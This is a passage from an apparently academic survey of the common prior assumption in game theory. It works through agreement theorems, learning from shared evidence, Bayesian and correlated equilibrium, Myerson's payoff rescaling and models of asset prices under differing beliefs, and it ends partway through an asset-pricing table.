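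Aumann's point about experts shows that some probabilities are better founded than others, but two experts may both have well-founded probabilities that differ. Hédoin also objects that it is arbitrary for economic models to let preferences vary from person to person while requiring everyone's probabilities to have the same source. Even one person's prior may be hard to identify. Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Testing for Priors*, argues that in common statistical problems we are uncertain which prior best represents our own beliefs, and offers a method that can produce several priors with an equal claim to represent them.

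Savage's theory gives each person her own probabilities, but Aumann argued in a footnote that Savage might have accepted a common prior. Savage wanted to leave no room for optimism or pessimism in a person's judgment, and he wrote that he would welcome any criteria of reasonableness he had overlooked. Aumann suggested adding the criterion that, if it is common knowledge that people are rational, risk-averse people with exactly the same information will never bet against each other, except to hedge. Aumann admitted he was speculating about Savage's reaction. But this criterion needs the same defence as the common prior, because someone who sees nothing wrong with Ada's 1/3 and Ben's 2/5 will see nothing wrong with a small bet between them.

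Another objection is that people have never all had "exactly the same information", because, as Hellman notes, they receive different sensory data from birth and interpret it in their own ways. Aumann could accept this, since in his abstract he allows "information" to include experience. Ben, for example, may once have worked in an industry where half the firms had low costs. But counting experience as information makes it even harder to find a disagreement that the doctrine excludes, and an economist who wants to apply the doctrine must specify a common prior over the lives that Ben might have led.

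### Reasonable people who disagree in public

Morris uses the agreement theorem to argue against common priors. If people had a common prior, they could not publicly disagree about anything. But apparently rational people often do, so economists who assume a common prior will fail to explain something important about the world. Lederman cites scientists who have debated for decades and jurors who have discussed a verdict at length. One could reply that these people are irrational, but then it is unclear who is rational. One could also deny that they have common knowledge of each other's opinions. Lederman thinks this reply is more promising, but pursues a third, that people can have the same prior without it being common knowledge that they do.

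In his first example, someone rolls a die and gets a 1. A player called Evens learns only which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 contains the number. A player called Odds learns only whether it is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). Both have a prior that makes all six numbers equally likely. If the number had been high, Odds would have had a different prior, in which 5 was four times as likely as each of the other numbers.

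Evens gives a probability of 1/2 to the number being even, whatever the number is. Odds gives this 1/3 if the number is low, because only one of 1, 2 and 3 is even, and also 1/3 if it is high, because the weights on 4, 5 and 6 are then 1, 4 and 1. Their disagreement is therefore common knowledge, although they have the same prior and both updated it correctly.

Odds and Evens do not have common knowledge that their priors are the same. Odds thinks the number might be 3. If it is 3, Evens thinks it might be 4, and if it is 4, Odds has the other prior. In Lederman's second example, two people commonly know that they share a prior, but not which one it is, and one openly gives a proposition probability 2/3 while the other openly gives it 1/2.

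These examples answer Morris's argument as an objection to the Uniqueness Thesis, because they show that people who respond identically to evidence may still disagree in public. But the beliefs in them are still inconsistent in Harsanyi's sense. His condition covers the beliefs of every type, including the Odds who would have had the other prior. The agreement theorem implies that no single distribution over the six numbers could produce all these posteriors, so an economist who explains a public disagreement this way has given up the common prior for the game as a whole.

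### Learning from shared experience

According to *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016), the typical justification for a common prior is that people who see the same evidence for long enough may come to agree, even if their initial beliefs differed. The paper traces a strong version of this argument to Savage, who held that someone who gives the truth a positive probability will eventually learn it if the evidence is informative.

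Suppose Ada gives a probability of 0.9 that a new furnace cuts costs, and Ben gives 0.5. An institute publishes a series of test results, and both owners know that each is favourable with probability 0.7 if the furnace cuts costs and 0.3 if it does not. Each favourable result multiplies their odds by 7/3, and each unfavourable one divides them by 7/3. After 20 favourable and 10 unfavourable results, their odds have grown by a factor of (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800, and both are more than 99.9% sure that the furnace cuts costs.

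David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version of this argument in 1962. If two people agree on which events have probability zero, their predictions about future signals eventually converge. The condition excludes an owner who is certain from the start that the furnace cannot work, since no test result would change her mind.

Even when the condition holds, the theorem concerns predictions of the signals, and people may agree on these without agreeing on what the signals mean. Acemoglu and colleagues study people who are slightly unsure how the signals relate to the truth. For example, suppose each owner is 99% sure of the long-run share of favourable results, give or take one percentage point:

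| | If the furnace works | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada expects** | 70% favourable | 30% favourable |
| **Ben expects** | 75% favourable | 25% favourable |

Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all the other possible shares. The share of favourable tests turns out to be 70%. Ada considers this almost 5,000 times as likely if the furnace works as if it doesn't, so she becomes practically certain that it works. Ben considers 70% equally unlikely in both cases, so his probability that the furnace works stays at 0.5. Both now expect 70% of future tests to be favourable, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies. Before the tests, each owner was about 99% sure of learning the truth and about 99% sure that the other would not.

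Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this fragility is general. However well two people understand the signals, adding a suitably chosen, arbitrarily small doubt can make both nearly certain that they will keep disagreeing substantially. This can happen even if they expect the same long-run shares, because one may still give the truth a low probability at the shares the other finds likely.

Acemoglu and colleagues use an analogy to explain why so many favourable tests leave Ben unmoved. A university president is deciding on a promotion, and a department chair tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three articles there would impress her, and five would impress her more. But if the candidate had 2,000, she would begin to doubt what the chair had told her about the journal.

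Shared experience can still produce agreement under some kinds of doubt. In one family of examples, disagreement persists if the probability of unexpected shares falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but not if it falls off quickly, as in a normal one. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that when the doubt is small, the two people's beliefs come very close and stay close for a long time before they can move apart. A common prior may therefore be a good approximation for people with plenty of shared evidence, though the argument gives less support to an exact common prior.

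Agreement can also take arbitrarily long. Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, consider people who all receive the same information and understand how it bears on an event, but whose priors may differ in any way. For any finite sequence of beliefs in which good news is possible exactly when bad news is, some prior produces that sequence by Bayes's rule. So unless we limit how far the priors can differ, no fixed amount of shared data guarantees that people's beliefs will be close.

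### The fear that anything could happen

Mailath and Samuelson conclude that models with different priors put "virtually no discipline" on how people's beliefs are related. Many economists similarly defend the common prior by arguing that a theory should rule something out, and that an economist who can choose each player's prior freely can explain whatever the players do.

Aumann gives an example in which two players choose at the same time, and whatever the row player wins, the column player loses. The table shows the row player's winnings:

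| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The row player can guarantee winning at least 1 by playing top, and the column player can guarantee losing no more than 1 by playing left. Aumann finds the case for these choices extremely compelling, and they are the game's only correlated equilibrium.

Now suppose the players have different priors. The row player always chooses middle or bottom, and the column player always chooses centre or right. She thinks she has a 2/3 chance of winning 9 from him and a 1/3 chance of losing 9 to him, while he thinks these chances are reversed. Each therefore expects to win 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 9 = 3, although one player's gain is always the other's loss. Neither wants to switch to the safe action, because she would get only 2 from top and he would get only 2 from left.

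Aumann adds that in any two-player game without weakly dominated actions (actions that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse), different priors can support an equilibrium in which both players expect almost their highest possible payoff. He thinks such results hide the conflict of interest that game theory is supposed to study.

This is a good reason to want restrictions on beliefs, but it does not show that people's priors are the same. A common prior also leaves the economist some freedom. Hédoin notes that, according to Morris, most justifications for the assumption are pragmatic, and that some economists prefer to represent differences in priors as errors in processing information or as differences in utility functions. An economist who can freely adjust the errors or the utility functions can still explain a great deal.

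Rescaled payoffs can represent a difference in priors, as in Kojevnikov and Song's surrogate game. In a blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson observes that this would make different priors as harmless an assumption as common ones. He adds that probabilities and utilities differ in meaning, since calling an event unlikely is different from saying that one cares little about its results.

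An economist can also limit how far the priors differ without making them equal. In Aumann's game, the row player prefers her risky action to top only if she gives the 9 a probability of at least 11/18. The column player prefers his to left only if he gives it at most 7/18. Both can therefore prefer their risky actions only if their probabilities differ by at least 2/9, so assuming a smaller difference rules this out. Hellman uses his bounds on disagreement to defend models with different priors on similar grounds. Several economic models with different priors also make definite predictions.

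### Whether a player needs more than her own probabilities

A committed subjectivist might be untroubled by Aumann's example, because the row player assigns a probability to each of her opponent's actions and does as well as she can given those probabilities. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) explored the implications of subjective probability for game theory and rejected the usual solution concepts, the rules for how rational players should play. They found that some standard distinctions, such as that between two-player and many-player games, no longer seemed important. They also thought that the search for solution concepts had blurred the difference between advising players and predicting what they will do.

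Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that this throws away important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. Solution concepts are attempts to work out what that implies. He thought these concepts could help a player form reasonable expectations even about opponents who are not completely rational.

Harsanyi is right that such information can matter. If one of Ben's prices is worse for him than another whatever Ada does, she should not expect him to charge it. But in Aumann's game the players' rationality does not rule out any choice. She might play middle because she expects centre. He might play centre because he expects bottom, she might play bottom because she expects right, and he might play right because he expects middle. Each of these choices is the best reply to the next, so the players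 can believe in each other's rationality at every step and still avoid top and left.

To reach top and left, we need something that connects the players' beliefs, such as a common prior. Aumann later tried to reconcile the two sides by assigning probabilities to the players' choices, as a subjectivist would, and deriving correlated equilibrium from them. He acknowledged that the common prior was the one part of his model that did not follow automatically from the Bayesian approach, so Kadane and Larkey's challenge still holds on that point.

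### Explaining where a prior came from

Hanson asks whether a person's prior fits her own beliefs about how she came to have it, rather than starting with a comparison of two people's evidence. If you learned that an experimenter had altered your brain to make you believe that fleas sing, you would have a reason to drop the belief. Hanson thinks ordinary differences in priors raise the same problem.

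Since standard models cannot express beliefs about the origins of priors, Hanson adds an imaginary earlier stage at which a person does not yet know which priors she and others will receive. Her probabilities at this stage are her *pre-prior*, *q*. He then imposes a condition he calls *pre-rationality*,

q(E | the priors that everyone received) = p(E)

for every event E, where *p* is the prior she received. In words, her prior should be what she would get by updating her pre-prior on the fact that she and the others received these particular priors.

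In his main example, two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is open (and infinite) or closed. Suppose the first gives an open universe a probability of 0.8, the second gives it 0.3, and the first believes they were just as likely to have received each other's priors, whether the universe is open or closed. Learning who received which prior would then give her no information about the universe, so her probability should be the same either way. But pre-rationality requires it to be 0.8 if she received the first prior and 0.3 if she received the second, which is a contradiction.

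She can keep her prior of 0.8 if she thinks the process that assigned the priors favoured her. Suppose she considers the two ways of assigning them equally likely overall. Her pre-prior for an open universe is then 0.55, the average of 0.8 and 0.3. By Bayes's rule, she must think that she was more than three times as likely to receive the 0.8 prior in an open universe as in a closed one. She must also think that, given her own prior, her colleague's provides no further information about the universe. The colleague must hold the corresponding beliefs about their own prior, so the two disagree about how their priors were assigned.

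Such beliefs are hard to reconcile with ordinary science. If a gene makes some people optimistic, Mendel's rules give siblings the same chance of inheriting it, whatever the size of the universe. Hanson concludes that people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. His argument relies only on consistency within each person's beliefs, since he does not assume that people have the same pre-priors.

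A critic of pre-rationality quoted in *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality* suspects that a self born in the Dark Ages would have made much less rational probability judgments, but says that self would simply have been mistaken. On this view, the first astronomer need not accept that 0.3 would have been the right probability if she had received the other prior. Hanson replied that someone who takes this view is not pre-rational as he defines it, and that his main purpose was to show that sane people who commonly believe that they are all sane do not agree to disagree.

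The critic's answer avoids the contradiction, but if the astronomer would have been mistaken with her colleague's prior, and chance alone decided who received which, she still needs a reason to think that she is not the one who is mistaken now. A subjectivist may reply that some beliefs have to be held without further reasons. Gul's doubts about a stage that never happened also apply to the pre-prior, which Hanson calls counterfactual. Hanson's argument is most persuasive where people already accept a symmetrical account of how they came to differ.

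### People who reason alike

Hédoin finds Aumann's defence purely formal and tries to do without prior beliefs. He starts from the philosopher David Lewis's account of how people come to share expectations. Suppose Ada and Ben have to break off a conversation, and he says that he will return to the same place tomorrow. Three things are then true:

- Both have reason to believe that he said it.
- His saying it indicates to both of them that they both have reason to believe he said it.
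- His saying it indicates to both of them that he will return.

One fact "indicates" another to Ada when believing the first would lead her to infer the second. The inference need not be a matter of logic. A driver who sees a red light infers from experience of how people drive that cars from the side will not stop.

Hédoin then assumes *symmetric reasoning*, which means that Ada and Ben draw the same inferences and believe this of each other. Ada expects Ben to return. Since she believes he reasons as she does, she infers that he expects her to expect it, and so on through every higher order. Neither needs a prior probability for his return. Hédoin proves that if players reason symmetrically about a game and maximise expected utility, we can construct a standard model of their beliefs in which they have a common prior.

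The common prior is then the economist's way of describing people who reason alike, so nobody needs to have held it at an earlier stage. Hédoin suggests that belonging to the same community may explain why people sometimes reason this way, and the economist Herbert Gintis similarly regards common priors as a product of common culture. This fits conventions such as traffic rules well. But Hédoin accepts that symmetric reasoning is a strong assumption that goes beyond Bayesianism and needs empirical support. This account also does not justify a common prior for Ada and Ben, who read the same figures in their survey of ten firms and drew different conclusions.

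## Equilibrium with and without a common prior

Economists who drop the common prior can still look for a Bayesian equilibrium, because its definition uses only what each type believes. Write tᵢ for player *i*'s type, t₋ᵢ for the types of all the other players, and pᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) for the probability that type tᵢ gives to the others' being of those types. A strategy sᵢ assigns an action to each of player *i*'s types. The players' strategies form a Bayesian equilibrium if, for every player *i*, every type tᵢ and every alternative action aᵢ,

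Σ pᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) × uᵢ(sᵢ(tᵢ), s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), t) ≥ Σ pᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) × uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), t)

where uᵢ is the player's payoff and both sums run over the others' possible types. The left side is what the type expects if she follows her strategy, and the right side is what she expects if she does something else.

Only posteriors appear in the equilibrium condition. A low-cost Ada needs the probability that Ben is low-cost, but not the probability that she herself is, and nothing in the condition relates her beliefs to Ben's. In equilibrium, Ada and Ben may disagree about how likely each type is, but they must agree about what each type will do, because the same s appears in everyone's inequality.

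Kojevnikov and Song point out that the definition is stricter in one way without a common prior. Economists who assume a common prior often require the inequality only for "almost every" type, ignoring sets of types that the prior gives probability zero. Without a common prior, there is no shared basis for deciding which types to ignore, so the inequality has to hold for every type.

A Bayesian game with finitely many players, types and actions always has an equilibrium. According to Hellman and Levy's *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States*, Harsanyi's method was to reduce the problem to finding a Nash equilibrium of an associated game of complete information. Nash had proved that every finite game of complete information has an equilibrium, possibly one in which players randomise. The associated game can be the Selten game, which treats every type as a separate player, even if the players'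 beliefs are inconsistent.

### Harsanyi's theorem for consistent games

If the beliefs are consistent, one can also use the Bayes-equivalent game G∗, in which a lottery with known odds draws the types. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, Harsanyi proved that any Nash equilibrium of G∗ yields a Bayesian equilibrium of the original game, and vice versa.

This follows because a plan that is best on average is also best for each type with positive probability. A type with probability zero could do anything in a Nash equilibrium of G∗, so the correspondence is exact only if R∗ has full support.

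Harsanyi supported his warning about the normal form with a numerical example from a cooperative game, in which players can make binding agreements. Such agreements depend on when the players commit. Before learning her costs, Ada might promise Ben a concession if they turn out high, in exchange for one from him if they turn out low. If she knows that her costs are high, she has no reason to offer this deal.

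Part II also uses the theory to analyse how a player can exploit an opponent's mistaken beliefs. A small poker game illustrates this. Ada and Ben each put $1 into a pot, and Ada draws a card that only she can see. She either folds, which gives Ben the pot, or bets another $1. If she bets, Ben can fold or call by adding $1 himself. If he calls, Ada takes the pot if her card is high, and Ben takes it if her card is low.

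Suppose half the cards are high and both players know it. Ada always bets on a high card. In equilibrium she also bluffs on a third of her low cards, and Ben calls two-thirds of her bets. Ada wins about 33 cents a hand on average.

Now suppose Ben believes that four-fifths of the cards are high, and Ada knows that he believes this and that he is wrong. Even if she bluffs on every low card, he thinks only one bet in five is a bluff. He expects to lose $1.20 by calling and $1 by folding, so he always folds. Ada therefore always bets and wins $1 a hand, three times as much as before.

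These beliefs are consistent with a common prior, although that prior is false. Ben has only one type, so his belief about the deck can serve as the prior, and Ada's posteriors fit it because she knows her own card. Ada plays an equilibrium of the game with Ben's prior, but she would calculate her winnings from the true odds.

### A zero-sum game that everyone wants to play

Inconsistent beliefs allow equilibria that no common prior could produce. In the earlier market example, Ada assigns probability 2/3 to their costs matching and Ben assigns 3/4, whatever their own types. Each owner privately chooses In or Out. If both choose In, they settle the earlier bet, so Ada pays Ben $1 if their costs match and Ben pays Ada $2.50 if they do not. If either chooses Out, no money changes hands.

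Suppose every type chooses In. As in the original bet, Ada then expects to gain 1/6 of a dollar and Ben 1/8, whatever their costs. Choosing Out would give them nothing, so no type wants to switch, and this is a Bayesian equilibrium. Both owners expect to gain even though one owner's gain is always the other's loss.

No common prior would allow this, for the same reason that a common prior rules out the bet itself. Each type can guarantee a payoff of zero by choosing Out, and the owners' expected payoffs under a single distribution must add up to zero. So in any equilibrium, every type with positive probability would expect exactly zero.

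The equilibria of a zero-sum game normally all give a player the same expected payoff, but in this game they do not. It is also an equilibrium for every type to choose Out, since nobody can start the bet alone. Everyone's payoff is then zero, and both owners prefer the equilibrium in which they bet.

### Moving the beliefs into the payoffs

Myerson's rescaling can turn this game, or any other with finitely many types, into one with a common prior. Let |T₋ᵢ| be the number of combinations of types that the other players might have. Replace each payoff uᵢ by

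ũᵢ(a, t) = |T₋ᵢ| × pᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) × uᵢ(a, t)

and let a lottery draw every player's type independently, with each of her types equally likely. Every combination of the others' types then has probability 1/|T₋ᵢ|, whatever the player's own type. So type tᵢ now expects

Σ (1/|T₋ᵢ|) × |T₋ᵢ| × pᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) × uᵢ = Σ pᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) × uᵢ

which is what she expected before. This holds for every combination of strategies, so the two games have the same Bayesian equilibria.

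In the betting game each owner faces two possible types, so |T₋ᵢ| is 2. Ada's payoffs are multiplied by 4/3 when the costs match and by 2/3 when they do not. The factors for Ben are 3/2 and 1/2. If both choose In, the payoffs become:

| | Ada | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Match, original** | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| **Match, rescaled** | −4/3 | +3/2 | +1/6 |
| **Mismatch, original** | +5/2 | −5/2 | 0 |
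| **Mismatch, rescaled** | +5/3 | −5/4 | +5/12 |

When matches and mismatches are equally likely, Ada still expects 1/6 and Ben still expects 1/8. Both can now gain under a common prior because the game is no longer zero-sum.

The rescaling works because a player's choices depend only on the product of her probabilities and her payoffs. An observer who knew only which strategies each type prefers could not separate the two, and so could not tell whether the players share a prior without learning the payoffs some other way. Payoffs are easy to measure in a bet for small sums, where we can count the dollars, but harder to measure when they include a player's tastes.

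The resulting prior is also arbitrary. Myerson's version makes all types equally likely, but Kojevnikov and Song use a more general factor, the probability a type assigns to t₋ᵢ divided by the probability of t₋ᵢ under the new prior. With finitely many types, any independent prior with full support can be used without changing the equilibria. We therefore can't infer anything about the players' beliefs from the new common prior.

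The altered payoffs no longer have their ordinary meaning. A transfer of $1 from Ada to Ben now seems to create value, so an economist can't add up payoffs to see whether a bet benefits the owners as a group. In a pricing game, Ada's profit from serving a given number of customers would depend directly on Ben's costs. To find out what happens if Ada becomes more confident that the costs match, the economist would have to change Ada's payoffs, even though her circumstances are the same.

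### Infinitely many types

Many economic models let costs or valuations take any value in a range, so they have infinitely many types and may have no equilibrium. However, Simon proved in *Games of Incomplete Information, Ergodic Theory, and the Measurability of Equilibria* that an equilibrium exists when there are countably many states and payoffs are bounded, whether or not there is a common prior. He took equilibria of larger and larger finite games and showed that a limit of these equilibria is an equilibrium of the whole game.

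He found a three-player game with a continuum of states that has no *measurable* equilibrium. A strategy is measurable if the set of types that choose each action is regular enough to have a probability. If a strategy isn't measurable, we may be unable to calculate its average payoff.

That left open whether such games at least have approximate equilibria, in which no type can gain more than some small amount by switching. In Hellman (2012), in *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria*, the answer is no, even with two players and two actions. The types in this game form endless chains, with the two players alternating along each chain. Each type observes an infinite sequence of plus and minus signs, which are as random as coin tosses, and chooses U or D. Her payoff depends on the first sign, her own action and the action of the next type in the chain, who sees the same sequence without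 its first sign:

| First sign and own action | Next type plays U | Next type plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Plus, U** | 1 | 0 |
| **Plus, D** | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Minus, U** | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Minus, D** | 1 | 0 |

If the next type's action is certain, a type who sees a plus wants to copy that action and a type who sees a minus wants to do the opposite. So her choice depends on the next type's choice, which depends on the choice after that, and every minus sign reverses the result. Roughly speaking, she needs to know whether the number of minus signs ahead of her is odd or even, but there are almost always infinitely many. No measurable strategy can depend on the whole infinite sequence in this way. Hellman shows that the game has no measurable approximate equilibrium in which every type is within 0.01 of her best payoff, and that this remains true after small changes to the payoffs or beliefs.

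The players in this game have a common prior, as Hellman notes in his thesis, so differing priors do not explain why it lacks a measurable equilibrium. The game does have an equilibrium in non-measurable strategies. One can find an equilibrium separately for each chain and its connected types, but combining them requires the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many selections without a rule for making them. Simon commented that the existence of an equilibrium in such games could be considered a philosophical question. The published version, *A game with no Bayesian approximate equilibria* (2014), uses this game to build another that has no equilibrium of any kind.

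Whether a game has an approximate equilibrium can also depend on whether the players' choices are evaluated ex ante, before they learn their types, or afterwards. Hellman and Levy report in *Equilibria Existence in Bayesian Games* that some games have approximate equilibria ex ante but none after the players learn their types. Large mistakes by a very small set of types hardly change the ex ante average payoff, but a Bayesian approximate equilibrium requires every type's choice to be close to optimal.

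Economists can avoid these problems by restricting what the players might know or believe. Hellman and Levy study games in which each type considers only finitely many states possible. They prove that a measurable equilibrium exists whenever a countable list generates all the events that can be common knowledge. If there is no such list, some game with the same information has no measurable equilibrium.

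Kojevnikov and Song's condition, *absolute continuity of beliefs*, applies directly to inconsistent beliefs. It requires a probability distribution under which the players' types and any other unknown facts are independent, and no type may assign positive probability to an event that has probability zero under this distribution. The players do not have to believe in the distribution. The game has a Bayesian equilibrium if this condition holds and payoffs are suitably bounded and continuous in the players' actions. Kojevnikov and Song prove this using the rescaled game, whose independent prior lets them apply existing results about games with a common prior.

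Any game with finitely many types and states meets the condition. So does the example of players with normal beliefs and different variances, which has no common prior. But the condition fails if all the players observe the same number, drawn from a continuous range. Each player is then certain of the exact number the others saw, and an independent distribution cannot give positive probability to every one of uncountably many numbers. Hellman's game fails it for the same reason, because each type gives positive probability to particular types of the other player. The condition therefore restricts how precisely players can identify one another's types, and a common prior does not guarantee it.

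### What follows from rationality alone

The equilibrium formula assumes that every player knows everyone's strategy. One can instead assume only that the players are rational and know this about each other, then work out what they might do. Tan and Werlang (1988) did this in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games* for games whose payoffs everyone knows. This leads to the same kind of repeated elimination as in rationalizability, with each further level of knowledge about rationality removing one more round of actions.

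If rationality is common knowledge, players choose only actions that survive every round of elimination. Tan and Werlang also proved the converse, that each surviving action is a best reply to some beliefs compatible with common knowledge of rationality. So this assumption cannot narrow the prediction further.

Aumann obtained more in 1987 by adding a common prior. His states describe everything, including what each player does, and in every state each player does as well as she can given her information. Take an action *a* that player *i* sometimes chooses, and any alternative *b*. In each information set where she chooses *a*, she expects at least as much from it as from *b*. Averaging over those information sets, with the prior *p* as weights, gives

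Σ p(a, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over the other players' actions a₋ᵢ. When one distribution satisfies this inequality for every player, action and alternative, it is a correlated equilibrium. Bayesian rationality gives the inequality for each player separately, and the common prior ensures that the same *p* appears in all of them. Gul objected to calling this result a consequence of Bayesian rationality for that reason.

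A common prior fixes the players' expected payoffs in Aumann's zero-sum game. The row player can guarantee herself 1 by playing top, and the column player can limit his loss to 1 by playing left. Under a common prior, her average gain equals his average loss, so both must be exactly 1, and she must expect exactly 1 whenever she moves.

She would play middle only if she expected top to pay her at most 1. Top pays 2 unless he plays left, so she would have to be certain that he will play left. But middle would then pay her −2, so she never plays it. The same argument rules out bottom, so she always plays top, and he always replies with left.

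Without a common prior, each player has her own prior *p*. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel showed in 1987 that if every player is rational given her own posteriors, the players can take exactly the actions that survive the repeated elimination. In Aumann's game nothing is eliminated, so the whole prediction comes from the common prior.

Aumann's result also depends on letting players have beliefs about their own actions. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, leave such beliefs out because it is hard to see how an observer could elicit them. They note that this difference affects the results that involve a common prior.

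### Why a third player matters

Nash equilibrium requires more than correlated equilibrium because the players must choose independently and predict each other's strategies correctly. In 1995 Aumann and Brandenburger worked out when players' beliefs about each other's actions, which they called conjectures, form a Nash equilibrium.

Two players do not need a common prior for their conjectures to form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Ada and Ben are rational, and each knows the payoffs, the other's conjecture and that the other is rational. If Ben thinks Ada might charge $5.40, that price must be a best reply to her conjecture about him, because he knows her conjecture and knows that she is rational. The same holds for Ada's conjecture about Ben. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best replies to the other, as a Nash equilibrium in randomised strategies requires.

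In a three-player game, Ada and Ben may have different conjectures about the third player, Carol. A game adapted from *Learning to play Bayesian games* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 2004) shows the consequences. Carol chooses *l* or *r* and gets the same payoff from both. Ada and Ben each choose between a safe action, U, which pays 3/4, and a risky one, D. D pays Ada 1 if Carol plays *l* and 0 otherwise, and it pays Ben 1 if Carol plays *r* and 0 otherwise.

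Ada believes Carol will play *l* with probability 0.9, and Ben believes she will play *r* with probability 0.9, so both choose D. All this can be common knowledge, and everyone is rational. But no Nash equilibrium has both of them choosing D, because Carol would have to play *l* and *r* with probability at least 3/4 each, which is impossible.

Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem for three or more players excludes such cases by assuming a common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures. The agreement theorem then implies that Ada and Ben have the same conjecture about Carol. The common prior also ensures that a player's conjecture treats the others' choices as independent. Tan and Werlang show that knowing one another's priors is not enough, using a three-player game in which each player's prior is common knowledge but behaviour need not fit a Nash equilibrium.

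This makes equilibrium without a common prior look somewhat arbitrary. If we give Carol private types that determine her choice, Ada and Ben can disagree about how likely each type is, and both can choose D in a Bayesian equilibrium. If Carol makes the same choices because she is indifferent, equilibrium requires Ada and Ben to agree about how likely each choice is. Dekel and Gul questioned why players should agree about strategies but not about the other things they are uncertain about, and Dekel and colleagues repeat the question.

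Dekel and Siniscalchi conclude that reasoning about other people's rationality cannot by itself produce equilibrium, and they think learning from experience may better justify Nash equilibrium. But people who learn each other's strategies may learn about the types too.

### Learning the strategies but not the types

Dekel and colleagues base their objection to equilibrium with different priors on a model of learning. Players meet repeatedly, with new types drawn each time from a fixed distribution that they do not know. They revise their beliefs until they reach a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which each player does as well as she can given her beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict the frequencies of whatever she observes.

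Which mistaken beliefs a player can keep depends on what she observes. If all players see the types after each round, they learn the true distribution of types and so end up with a common prior. If they observe nothing, almost any beliefs can survive, and players may use any strategy that is not dominated ex ante. Learning does not lead specifically to the equilibria with different priors in either case.

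In Dekel and colleagues' version of the three-player game, Carol privately learns whether nature has picked L or R, and she earns 1 for choosing the matching action. Ada believes that L has probability 0.9, and Ben believes that R does. In a Bayesian equilibrium with these priors, both know that Carol will match her type, and both choose D. If L and R are in fact equally likely and everyone sees Carol's actions, Ada and Ben soon notice that she plays *l* about half the time. D is then worth only 1/2 to each of them, so both switch to U.

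Carol's type affects Ada and Ben only through her action, which economists call *private values*. Dekel and colleagues prove that if a game has private values and players see each other's actions, the strategies in self-confirming equilibria are exactly those in Nash equilibria with the true, and therefore common, prior. The same is true without private values if players see their own payoffs and no two combinations of actions and types give a player the same payoff, because she can then work out everyone's actions and types from her payoff.

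For example, if Ada and Ben repeated the bet on matching costs many times, with new costs drawn each time, both would see how often the costs matched. Ben gains on average only if the costs match more than 5/7 of the time, and Ada only if they match less often than that. One of them would therefore eventually find that the bet does not pay and choose Out.

Some false beliefs persist. In the poker game, Ben correctly expects Ada to bet every time. He always folds, so he never sees her cards and never discovers that only half of them are high. But a player who learns so little can also be wrong about other things.

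Dekel and colleagues give an example in which the mistake is about strategy. A player's type is +1 with probability 2/3 and −1 otherwise. She chooses +1 or −1 and earns her type times her action, so her action always matches her type. Her opponent also chooses +1 or −1, and earns the product of her type and both actions. He should choose +1, which would always earn him 1.

Suppose he knows the odds of the types but sees only her actions, which are +1 in two-thirds of the rounds. He might think that she plays +1 whenever her type is −1 and randomises evenly when it is +1. That would also produce +1 in 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3 of the rounds, so his theory fits what he sees. Given this theory, his best choice is −1, and he loses 1 in every round without noticing. The players' beliefs about types are correct, but their behaviour is not a Nash equilibrium.

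An economist who defends an equilibrium with different priors by appeal to learning therefore has to explain how the players saw enough to learn the strategies but too little to learn the types. Dekel and colleagues find a special case in which this works, but they consider the necessary assumptions very restrictive. They still think that some situations are better modelled without a common prior, but they object to using Nash equilibrium uncritically in those models. A self-confirming equilibrium might describe the players in them better.

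The objection is weaker when the same situation does not recur. If Ada's and Ben's costs have been the same for years, for example, they cannot learn from a series of new draws. Dekel and colleagues also analyse types that are fixed permanently. With private values and observed actions, they find that learning leads to a Nash equilibrium of the game with the players' actual payoffs, so the players' beliefs about types no longer affect the result.

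Players might also reach an equilibrium by thinking about the game before they have played it. Dekel and colleagues accept that different priors may then be sensible, but they doubt that players could do the necessary calculations, or could agree on an equilibrium when there are several. Ada and Ben would face the second difficulty the first time they were offered the bet, since it is an equilibrium for everyone to choose In and also for everyone to choose Out.

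## Economic models in which priors differ

Investors in a new company, or litigants facing an unfamiliar judge, usually have to act before experience can resolve their disagreements. Economists have used differing priors to explain why investors pay more for shares than they think the dividends are worth, and why litigants take years to settle. Economists studying auctions have also shown how much a seller's profit can depend on knowing the bidders' exact beliefs.

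### Paying more than anyone thinks an asset is worth

Suppose an asset will pay either $1 or nothing. News about it will arrive first, and everyone thinks good and bad news equally likely. One group of investors, the believers, are sure the asset will pay after good news and not after bad news. The sceptics think the news is meaningless and give payment a probability of 1/2 either way.

| | Before the news | After good news | After bad news |
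|---|---|---|---|
| **Value to believers who must keep it** | $0.50 | $1.00 | $0 |
| **Value to sceptics who must keep it** | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| **Market price** | $0.75 | $1.00 | $0.50 |

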